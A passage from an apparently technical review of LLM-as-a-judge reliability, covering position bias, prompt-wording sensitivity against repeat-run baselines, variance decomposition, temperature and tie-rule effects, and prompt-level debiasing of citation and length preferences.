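*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) addresses the bias by changing how the model processes the answers. A language model normally reads from left to right, so it can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The paper's method, PINE, lets the model use each answer when processing the other, regardless of their order in the prompt. On pairs that test reasoning, PINE usually raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. It requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with judges that a company offers only as a service.

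The third way to reduce position bias is to train the judge. *FairJudge* trains a judge on pairs of verdicts about the same material, with one verdict marked as better, after changes that preserve the material's meaning. A later stage rewards the judge when its scores and its pairwise choices agree. Answer order suits this kind of training because swapping two answers is easy and doesn't change the correct verdict. If the training rewarded only consistency, a judge could earn the reward by always declaring a tie, so the training also has to reward picking the better answer.

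## Prompt sensitivity: separating wording from chance

Rewording an instruction may change the question, unlike swapping the order of two answers, so a different verdict could be correct. A study of prompt sensitivity therefore has to rule out both a change in meaning and the disagreement that occurs when the same prompt is run more than once.

### What makes two instructions equivalent

Bellibatlu (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked judges to check statements with instructions such as these two:

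- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The two instructions look equivalent because both name the same quality, allow the same two answers and use "YES" to mean that the statement is true. Neither sets a stricter standard. If an instruction had the judge decide whether the statement contains an error, the same two answers would have opposite meanings, so a consistent judge would have to change its answer.

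Bellibatlu uses a program to check that both instructions in a pair request the same answers, in the same direction, about the right quality. The program can't check whether "accurate" and "factually correct" set the same standard. Someone might call a misleading statement factually correct but not accurate. Nobody independently rated the 40 pairs of instructions in the current version of the benchmark, so their equivalence is an assumption. It seems a reasonable one, and Bellibatlu publishes all the instructions so that readers can judge it.

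In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had people check looser rewordings. One instruction is to judge whether a response is understandable, and another is to judge whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Three people rated each pair on whether both instructions set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. That is high, but it leaves room for real differences, since a dense answer can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

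They also had ten people grade responses with the reworded instructions. This is a better test because people may call two instructions equivalent and still apply them differently. Agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is usually close to Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.63, so it is unclear how consistently they graded.

### Identical prompts as a baseline

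Chance alone can change many verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 difficult requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark at temperature zero. Running the same judge prompt again changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of the requests. The total score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

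When Yorke added a description of the task to the judge prompt, the outcome changed on 23.3% of the requests. As in Rao and Callison-Burch's test of rubric prompts, identical reruns account for most of that. Yorke ran each version of the prompt at least twice and subtracted the average change on identical reruns:

| Change to the judge prompt | Outcomes changed | Changed on identical reruns | Excess | Change in total score |
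|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description added | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points | +0.5 |
| Accuracy put first | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points | −0.5 |
| Verdict only, no reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points | −4.1 |

All of these change more than the wording. The second gives the judge new criteria, and the third also drops the instructions to write its own answer and look for errors. The first two had only modest effects on the total score. The third had a large effect, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

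The table also shows why both prompts need repeats. Rerunning the original prompt changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the verdict-only prompt changed 5.6%, probably because chance can affect a long written assessment at more points. Subtracting only the first figure gives an excess of 20.5 points for the verdict-only prompt, while subtracting only the second gives 36.0.

The same happens with judges other than GPT-4.1. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that some judges, even at temperature zero, ranked different models highest on identical reruns. When Subasic and colleagues sent each prompt five times, agreement between runs (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.89 near temperature zero and 0.39 at temperature 0.7. Yagubyan found that, at temperature 1, a second template changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, though some of those changes may also be due to chance.

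### JudgeSense

The current version of JudgeSense applies the same subtraction to many more judges. It has 880 items in four tasks:

- rating the coherence of a text from 1 to 5 (250 items)
- deciding whether a statement is factually correct (250)
- choosing the more relevant of two passages (250)
- choosing the better of two answers (130)

Each item comes with two wordings of the instruction, and the items that offer a choice appear in both orders. Bellibatlu tested 25 judges, all but one at temperature zero, and also sent them identical prompts again. The measure is

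$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on repeats}$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that rewording the instruction costs some agreement. These are the results for six judges on coherence, with the size of the loss in the last column:

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on repeats | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.298 |
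| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.832 | 0.904 | 0.072 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.840 | 0.902 | 0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) | 0.628 | 0.630 | 0.002 |

Llama 3.1 8B never changed its score when given an identical prompt again, so wording must explain why a third of its scores changed when the prompt was reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed more of its scores than Llama did when the prompt was reworded, but it changed just as many when the same prompt was repeated. Although its raw agreement across wordings is the lowest in the table, there is no sign that wording affected its scores.

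Averaged over judges, the losses are:

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | No |

A loss of 0.057 means that rewording the instruction changes about six more verdicts in 100 than sending the same prompt again.

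The last column uses 0.02 as the smallest loss worth caring about, because showing that a loss is above zero proves very little. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two wordings, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The loss can't be negative, and it is zero only if both wordings give the same probabilities. With enough data, almost any rewording would produce a statistically significant loss. Bellibatlu chose the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results and says so. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass.

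Whether preference and relevance pass the threshold depends on how many of the judges are independent. The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they may also share a weakness for certain wordings, and counting them as independent makes the average look more certain than it is. All four tasks pass if every judge is treated as independent. Grouping the judges by vendor makes the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and then only coherence and factuality pass. Preference narrowly misses, with a p-value of about 0.04 before correcting for four tests.

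JudgeSense includes no OpenAI judges and only English material. It also can't show which wording gives the most consistent verdicts, because each item appears with only one pair of wordings, so any difference in consistency between wordings could come from the items.

Looser rewordings seem to matter more. Subasic and colleagues ran five judges, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, at close to temperature zero on an original prompt and four rewrites by Claude 3 Opus. Fleiss' kappa across the wordings averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 on identical prompts. It was 0.69 for checking whether an answer followed from its evidence and 0.28 for rating chat answers from 1 to 10. Some rewrites also changed the role given to the judge or the description of the output, which are larger changes than those in the JudgeSense pairs. The rewrites had an equivalence rating of 76, so part of the drop may come from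 differences in meaning. But people using the same instructions agreed much more closely than the judges by either of the measures above, so differences in meaning are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### Five levels and two

Coherence loses about three times as much as factuality, and much of the gap comes from the scale. A five-point scale has four boundaries that a score can cross, compared with one for a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a judge gives four texts 5, 4, 3 and 2 with one wording, and 4, 4, 4 and 1 with another. Three of the four scores change, each by one point. If we group 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", only the third text changes.

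Bellibatlu did this with the real scores, including the repeats, and the average coherence loss fell 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. The remaining loss is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. The exact percentage depends on where the cut falls, and would have been different with a cut between 2 and 3.

Someone who grades on a five-point scale will face the larger loss, though mostly as one-point changes. The smaller figure is fairer for comparing tasks. A change in wording can also make a judge less confident in a yes without changing its verdict, so the small losses on two-option tasks don't prove that wording has little influence there.

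### When a noisy judge looks stable

Subtracting repeat disagreement has a side effect, which the formula for the expected loss makes clear. Suppose two judges both lean towards "yes" with one wording and towards "no" with the other:

| Judge | "Yes", wording 1 | "Yes", wording 2 | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on repeats | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
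| Noisy | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The noisy judge's loss is close to zero, but the judge is not stable, because it contradicts itself almost half the time when given an identical prompt again. Subtracting the disagreement due to chance is still correct, since wording has less influence on this judge's verdicts.

Bellibatlu found the same pattern with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its coherence loss was 0.206 through a direct connection but only 0.124 inside an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of 50 and didn't expose the temperature. The judge looked less sensitive in the harness because agreement on repeats fell more (from 0.998 to 0.684) than agreement across wordings (from 0.792 to 0.560).

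For this reason, the averages exclude the 11 of 98 results where agreement on repeats is below 0.90. This biases the averages away from zero, because it removes results that noise has pushed towards zero. Including them lowers the average coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.158 and hardly changes the other averages. It therefore helps to read the repeat column first.

### What the withdrawn versions got wrong

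The first version of JudgeSense, from April 2026, reported that nine judges contradicted themselves on about 37% of factuality pairs, and traced this to one of its five instructions. That instruction asked whether the response contained factual errors, so "YES" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other four, and the scoring counted two correct answers as a contradiction.

Five instructions make ten possible pairs, four of which include the reversed instruction. If all pairs are equally common, a judge that answers every instruction correctly will seem to contradict itself 40% of the time. All nine judges did so about 40% of the time before six rejected pairs were removed. The rate barely varied from judge to judge, which suggests that the test is at fault.

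In that version, GPT-4o-mini checked all 500 pairs for equivalence and approved 494, so it must have passed most of the reversed ones. Asking a model whether two prompts mean the same thing is evidently not enough. Checking that each verdict means the same thing under both prompts would have caught the problem.

In the tasks that offered a choice, the fault was that the correct option always came first. Eight of the nine judges answered "A" every time, which gave them perfect agreement across wordings. The current version shows the options in both orders.

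In a superseded version with three judges, all from Anthropic, Bellibatlu claimed that the task matters more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu has withdrawn this claim too. The three judges behaved alike because they were closely related models, and with 25 judges the differences between judges are about as large as the differences between tasks. Individual results have also changed a lot between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with itself across wordings on 99.2% of coherence pairs in the first version and 82.8% in the current one.

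### Four sources of variation

When the judge compares two responses, their order can also change the verdict, and the effect of order may depend on the prompt's wording. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) run every prompt several times with the responses in each order, then split the disagreement into four parts to separate these sources.

Let $P_{ko}$ be the list of probabilities for each verdict with prompt $k$ and order $o$. Let $P_k$ be its average over the two orders, $P^o$ its average over the $K$ prompts, and $\bar{p}$ the overall average. Then

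$$U_{prompt} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert P_k - \bar{p} \rVert^2 \qquad U_{order} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o \lVert P^o - \bar{p} \rVert^2$$

$$U_{int} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k,o} \lVert P_{ko} - P_k - P^o + \bar{p} \rVert^2 \qquad U_{call} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k,o} \left(1 - \lVert P_{ko} \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Call variation, $U_{call}$, is the chance that two calls with the same prompt and order disagree. The interaction, $U_{int}$, is the part of the order effect that differs from prompt to prompt. The four parts add up to the chance that two verdicts disagree when each comes from a randomly chosen prompt and order.

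For example, suppose a judge picks response A with these probabilities and otherwise picks B:

| | A first | A second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With prompt 1, the judge favours A when A comes first, but with prompt 2 the order makes no difference. Prompt, order and their interaction each contribute 0.02 to the disagreement, and call variation contributes 0.42. The total, 0.48, matches the direct calculation, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4. Almost all the disagreement in this example would occur even if the prompt were never reworded.

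### The correction for few repeats

Nobody sees the probabilities, only a few verdicts per prompt, and this creates a bias. Toss one fair coin four times under each of 48 different labels. Some labels will get three or four heads, so the labels will seem to matter. In the same way, a random judge appears to be sensitive to wording. With $R$ calls for each combination of prompt and order, the simple estimate of prompt variation is too high by an average of

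$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{call}$$

The simple estimate is biased because it counts each call as agreeing with itself. Feng, Meng and colleagues remove this bias by comparing only different calls. They tested the correction by giving identical prompts different hidden labels, so the true prompt variation was zero. With two calls per combination, the simple estimate was 0.0406 and the corrected estimate was −0.0053. The slightly negative value is not a problem, because an unbiased estimate of zero must sometimes be negative.

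The correction can change which judge looks more sensitive. On 50 items with six prompts and four calls, the simple estimate of sensitivity was 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. After correction, the estimates were 0.005 and 0.018. Qwen had seemed more sensitive only because its calls were more random. The reversal is well supported for those 50 items, but the interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

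Wording wasn't the main source of disagreement for any of the four judges in that comparison. Variation between calls made up 76% of the total for Qwen and 88.5% for GPT-OSS, and order was the largest source for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Lower temperature and dependence on wording

Feng, Meng and colleagues show with a small model that setting the temperature to zero can make a judge more dependent on wording, even though it makes the judge more repeatable.

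Take two prompts and two possible verdicts, with no order effect. With the first prompt the judge leans towards A by a logit gap of $a$, and with the second it leans towards B by the same amount. At temperature $T$,

$$U_{prompt} = \frac{1}{2}\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{a}{2T}\right) \qquad U_{call} = \frac{1}{2\cosh^2\!\left(\frac{a}{2T}\right)}$$

With $a = 1$:

| Temperature | P(A), prompt 1 | P(A), prompt 2 | Prompt variation | Call variation |
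|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.107 | 0.393 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.487 | 0.013 |

The judge's underlying preferences are the same in both rows, and the total variation stays at 0.5. At temperature 1, most of the disagreement comes from random draws. At 0.2, each prompt gives nearly the same verdict every time, so the choice of prompt decides the result. If both prompts leaned towards A, lowering the temperature would instead bring their verdicts closer together. The model also connects to JudgeSense, because with two prompts the expected loss is twice the prompt variation. Here that loss is 0.21 at temperature 1 and 0.97 at temperature 0.2.

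To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 items, 48 prompts, both orders and four calls each:

| Temperature | Call variation | Prompt variation, simple estimate | Prompt variation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.054 |

The corrected prompt variation rose 4.79-fold. The simple estimate showed none of this rise, because at temperature 1 about four fifths of that estimate was bias from having few calls. A second set of calls gave a 5.5-fold rise, and prompt variation also rose on 320 new items and with 24 new prompts. The rise was smaller for Gemma 4 31B, at 0.014.

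Lowering the temperature made Qwen's verdicts more consistent even across wordings, so this isn't an argument for a high temperature. Single verdicts from different prompts agreed 57% of the time at temperature 1 and 71% at temperature zero. At temperature zero, the remaining disagreement has a different source and therefore needs a different remedy. Repeating the same prompt reveals almost none of it. Order matters more than wording here as well, since Qwen's order variation rose from 0.055 to 0.178.

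### How the tie rule changes the result

Whether lowering the sampling temperature improves the final decisions depends partly on how a program combines the votes. Feng, Meng and colleagues collected votes in groups of four, using two prompts and showing the responses in both orders for each. Their original rule picked a response only if it had more votes than any other verdict, and otherwise gave no decision. The alternative rule used a fair coin toss when each response had two votes.

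For Qwen, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of two-two ties from 19.1% to 38.8%. Breaking ties with a coin toss adds half the tie rate to accuracy, because the toss is right half the time. Switching from the original rule to a coin toss therefore raises the measured effect of lowering the temperature by half the increase in ties, or 9.84 percentage points. On the same votes, lowering the temperature reduced accuracy by 1.9 points under the original rule and raised it by 8.0 points with the coin toss. The shift between these two effects is clearly different from zero, although neither effect is on its own.

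Most of the ties came from position bias. Across five sets of votes at temperature zero, Qwen chose the first response all four times in 905 of 929 ties. Under the original rule, lowering the temperature also reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 points, so it mainly turned wrong decisions into no decision. That is a much bigger improvement if a person reviews the undecided cases than if the program discards them.

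### A changed format that left most verdicts alone

Some studies have found that wording matters little. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), simulated users argued with chatbots about contested topics, and a judge classified each chatbot's last reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. The original judge prompt asked for the verdict inside tags. When the researchers replaced this with a structured format that put the evidence and reasons first, the judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92.0%).

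When four judges used the same prompt, each pair agreed on 78% to 90% of conversations. The choice of judge therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the format. The researchers didn't repeat an identical prompt, so some of the 24 changed verdicts may be due to chance, which would make the effect of the format even smaller.

This result is broadly consistent with JudgeSense, where most judges also agreed with themselves on 88% to 98% of factuality items across wordings. Four categories leave less room for small shifts than a five-point scale does. The result also covers only one judge and one change of format. In Yorke's experiment, a format that removed the reasoning had a far larger effect.

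### Rigid answer matching

A more basic objection is that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of each prompt. They marked the answers both by fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or searching the text for an expected pattern, and by having an LLM judge decide whether each answer matched the correct one.

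On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt wordings when fixed rules were used to mark the answers. The standard deviation was 0.28 with fixed rules and 0.005 with the LLM judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. For maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's, so an LLM isn't always necessary.

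Hua and colleagues varied the prompts given to the models under test but kept the judge's prompt fixed, so their results don't show that a judge stays consistent when its own instructions change. Their judge was also given the correct answer, which makes the task much easier than rating coherence. Human checkers found that the answers to all 12 wordings were either all correct or all incorrect on 73% of questions. The researchers consider this minimal variation, but on the other 27%, at least one wording changed the result.

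The warning about rigid matching still applies to judges. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a loss of 0.158 on relevance, far more than most judges. Its outputs were unreadable 33% of the time with one wording and 12% with the other. Some relevance instructions ask for "A or B only" and others leave out "only", which may have encouraged longer replies. JudgeSense counts an unreadable output as a disagreement, so much of this loss comes from the format of the replies rather than a change of judgement. The judge also refused to answer a quarter of these prompts, which were about COVID-19. Bellibatlu reports refusals separately and doesn't treat this result as evidence about wording.

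### Ninety relevance prompts and human labels

Verdicts can agree across wordings and still be wrong. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, compared the verdicts from different prompts with human labels. They asked 15 experts and 15 language models to write judge prompts for three tasks: deciding whether a passage is relevant to a search query, rating its relevance from 0 to 3, and choosing the more relevant of two passages. Of the resulting 90 prompts, 72 were usable.

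Three judges then applied the prompts, at temperature zero, to search results with official human labels. The next table gives the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of the three. The first two rows show Cohen's kappa with the human labels, and the last row shows how often the judge picked the passage that people rated higher, in both orders.

| Task | Model-written prompts: mean | Variance | Expert-written prompts: mean | Variance |
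|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not | 0.434 | 0.003 | 0.270 | 0.098 |
| Relevance from 0 to 3 | 0.215 | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.001 |
| Choice of two passages | 0.849 | 0.000 | 0.578 | 0.139 |

Arabzadeh and Clarke write that the 0–3 ratings were the most sensitive to the prompt, but these variances show that the other two tasks varied far more, at least for expert-written prompts. The smaller judges show the same pattern. Their 0–3 ratings barely agreed with people's, with average kappas of 0.10 or less, so there was little agreement for a better or worse prompt to change.

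The variance for the experts' prompts on choosing a passage is close to the highest possible if the best prompts reach about 0.85. That would happen if roughly a third of the prompts scored near zero and the rest did about as well as the model-written ones. Such a split would probably come from some prompts failing outright rather than from subtle differences in phrasing. The program may have been unable to read the output properly, or the judge may have kept choosing the same position. The researchers did have to clean up wordy replies from some of the prompts.

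The writers worked independently from the same guidelines, so their prompts differ in content as well as wording. The study also didn't run any judge twice on the same prompt. For both reasons, it doesn't isolate prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. It does show what can happen when competent people write their own prompts for the same task without first testing them against human labels. No prompt was best for every judge, though an established one that breaks relevance into aspects such as trustworthiness did consistently well on the 0–3 ratings.

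## Telling the judge what to ignore, and averaging over prompts

Many judge prompts tell the judge not to favour long or polished answers, with mixed results. Tripathi and colleagues used a pairwise prompt that warned against length and position bias, but a change of style still flipped many choices. In tests by Xu and colleagues, telling judges to ignore the order of a rubric barely helped.

### Warnings that name a bias

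Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested longer warnings. Each named a bias, explained it and told the judge to disregard it, while the ordinary prompt only asked the judge to be objective. The table shows accuracy without and with the warning, on 500 items per bias. The last row shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the two answers swapped places.

| Warning about | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
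|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |
| Order | 87.4% → 85.6% | 80.0% → 83.9% | 83.7% → 86.4% |

The warning about citations helped a lot. The other changes were all under 4 points, and some were small losses.

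But this test can't detect over-correction. In every citation item, only the wrong answer had fake citations, and the judge couldn't declare a tie, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%. The items on tone and formatting have the same design.

Yin and colleagues also had each judge review its own verdict for bias and then decide again. The warning had not changed Gemma's accuracy on the length items, but this review raised it to 91.6%. The review was less useful against fake citations, where it corrected 28 of the 106 verdicts that Claude got wrong, while the warning corrected 62.

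A warning could also backfire if the judge's bias runs the other way. Soumik (2026), in a third paper called *Judging the Judges*, paired answers with longer versions that added no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer version more often than the shorter one, by 44 and 40 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version by 12 points, so telling it not to favour long answers could make its bias worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar problem in reward models, where attempts to remove a length bias can make a model prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

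### Five instructions about citations

Testing whether a warning makes a judge's verdicts worse requires pairs where the judge should still prefer one answer. Zhao, Wang and Chen built such a test, TraceJudgeBench, in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They started with 200 pairs of answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one also had citations that repeated the same evidence. When the prompt asked which answer was better overall, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

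The source titles seem to cause this preference. GPT-5.5 still chose the decorated answer 58.8% of the time when the only decoration was source titles, but almost never when it was only padding.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the evaluation is for. Someone who wants to check an answer may reasonably prefer one that names its sources, and the prompt asked only for the better answer. The preference is a problem if the evaluation is meant to measure content alone.

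The researchers then tried five instructions of rising strictness:

| Instruction | What it asks of the judge |
|---|---|
| Plain | Choose the better answer overall, or a tie if they are equally good |
| Warning | The same, but don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced |
| Quality | Ignore citations, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information |
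| Correctness first | Judge correctness, then use the completeness of the support or reasoning to separate equally correct answers |
| Strict | Choose a tie if both final answers are correct and the same, even if their support or reasoning differs |

They tested these on two sets of 100 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The two answers in every pair reached the same correct conclusion. In the "clear gap" set, the answer with citations left out a necessary step. Two people checked these pairs, and both preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. In the "borderline" set, the answer with citations was only a little less specific, and people mostly called these pairs ties. The table shows how often each judge declared a tie.

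| Judge | Pairs | Plain | Warning | Quality | Correctness first | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Clear gap | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clear gap | 0% | 2.5% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Clear gap | 0.5% | 3% | 17% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Clear gap | 0% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Clear gap | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Borderline | 32.2% | 78.5% | 99.5% | 99% | 100% |
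| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Borderline | 51.5% | 80.5% | 93% | 98.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Borderline | 70% | 97.5% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |

On the borderline pairs, GPT-5.5 with the plain instruction chose the slightly worse answer with citations 50.5% of the time, compared with 24.5% for DeepSeek and 10% for Claude. The mild warning was enough to reduce all three rates to zero. On the pairs with clear gaps, it added at most 3 ties per 100 comparisons. It looks like the best choice of the five, although the results for answers with equal content compare only the plain and strict wording.

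The high tie rates under the strict instruction are less alarming than they look. The instruction requires a tie on exactly these pairs, so the fault lies with the prompt rather than with a judge that follows it.

The correctness-first instruction provides better evidence of lost resolution. It tells the judge to use missing support to separate the answers, but Claude still called a tie at least once on 42 of the 100 clear-gap pairs. People had called only about 5 of those 42 a tie, barely more than the about 4 expected if Claude had picked pairs at random.

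The size of the loss depends on the material. On 50 pairs of financial calculations where one answer skipped a step, Claude chose the complete answer 94% of the time with the correctness-first instruction, and DeepSeek chose it 46% of the time. Claude's rate was 91% when that instruction was reworded, but a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties.

With the plain instruction, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 99.5% of the time when the gap in quality was clear, even though the other answer had citations. Citations seem to have mattered mainly when the answers were otherwise similar. But the answer with citations was always the worse one in this set, so a judge that had become biased against citations would also have done well.

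### Three kinds of tie

Zhao and colleagues separate three kinds of tie, because a rising tie rate can be good or bad:

- An **equivalence tie** is correct because the answers have the same content. One question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes and give the same evidence, but one repeats it in a citation block.
- A **calibrated tie** is reasonable because people can't separate the answers reliably either. For instance, one answer might say "both men were American, so yes" and the other "the evidence on both men supports yes".
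- A **resolution-destroying tie** hides a difference that people agree on. Another question asks where descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers say Coahuila, Mexico, and cite evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only one includes the fact that connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles.

The total number of ties doesn't separate these cases, so an evaluation has to include pairs whose right verdict is known.

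Rules for combining verdicts can also make a judge worse at telling answers apart. Soumik used pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, and counted a pair as a tie if the judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Agreement with the correct labels fell for all five judges, for example from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o.

### Removing the presentation before comparing

Zhao and colleagues also tested a two-step method called TRACE:

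1. The judge turns both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning and missing support. It leaves out source titles, citation marks and other presentation.
2. In a separate call, the judge compares the records without seeing the original answers.

With this method, the five judges chose the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of the clear-gap comparisons. The three commercial judges also declared a tie on every pair with equal content. The method therefore removed the preference for citations, and the judges still recognized real differences between answers. It takes two calls instead of one, uses about four times as many tokens and costs five to six times as much.

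Some judges don't need averaging over prompts. With the correctness-first instruction, GPT-5.5 distinguished the answers in 99% of pairs with a clear gap, using a single call. In another test, it declared a tie in 398 of 400 comparisons between complete answers with and without citations. The extra calls make more sense for Claude and DeepSeek.

The first step is itself a judgment, because the model has to notice that support is missing before it can fill in the field for it. Once the model has recorded the gap, little is left to compare. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and their results can't show how much each step contributes.

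The method still has some use despite this objection, because a person can check a record against the original answer more easily than they can check an overall preference. But the objection limits what we can conclude from the 96.5% to 100% figures. One answer in each clear-gap pair lacked supporting information, and the record has a field for that. If the better answer instead had a clearer explanation, the first step might remove that difference along with the citations. The model is also given both answers, citations included, when it writes the records, so the citations could still influence what it records. A fairer test would use flaws that the fields don't name and have the model write each record without seeing the other answer.

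### What averaging over prompts removes

If no single wording is clearly right, a team can use several and average the verdicts. To see what this achieves, suppose that a judge's error on a response has three independent parts. One is the same for every prompt, one depends on the wording, and one changes from call to call. If their variances are $\sigma_c^2$, $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average over $K$ wordings with $R$ calls each has an error variance of

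$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{KR}$$

With variances of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10:

| Design | Calculation | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one call | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.40 |
| One prompt, five calls | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Five prompts, one call each | 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited prompts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If you can make five calls to the judge, using five wordings once each is better than repeating one wording five times, because it reduces the error specific to each wording as well as the random variation between calls. But no number of wordings reduces the error they all share. For example, GPT-5.5's preference for citations was still 85.8% after averaging over three wordings and both answer orders.

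Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this limit as an effective number of judges. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

In the example above, any two prompts share half of their error variance, so $\bar\rho$ is 0.5. Five prompts are therefore equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of prompts would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.5, or 2, independent ones.

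Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between judges' errors for five open models, each given one prompt for choosing between answers and another for scoring them. The correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Judges that used the same kind of prompt shared no more errors than judges that used different kinds. Changing the prompt may still help a single model, because the two versions of a model shared fewer errors than different models did on one dataset, though they shared more on another. Two wordings of one instruction differ much less than choosing and scoring do, so judges that differ only in wording probably share more errors.

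Other panels were worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries that used one Qwen3 model with one prompt, so a jury of any size would be worth barely more than one judge. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), where judges predicted the results of A/B tests, 16 votes were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

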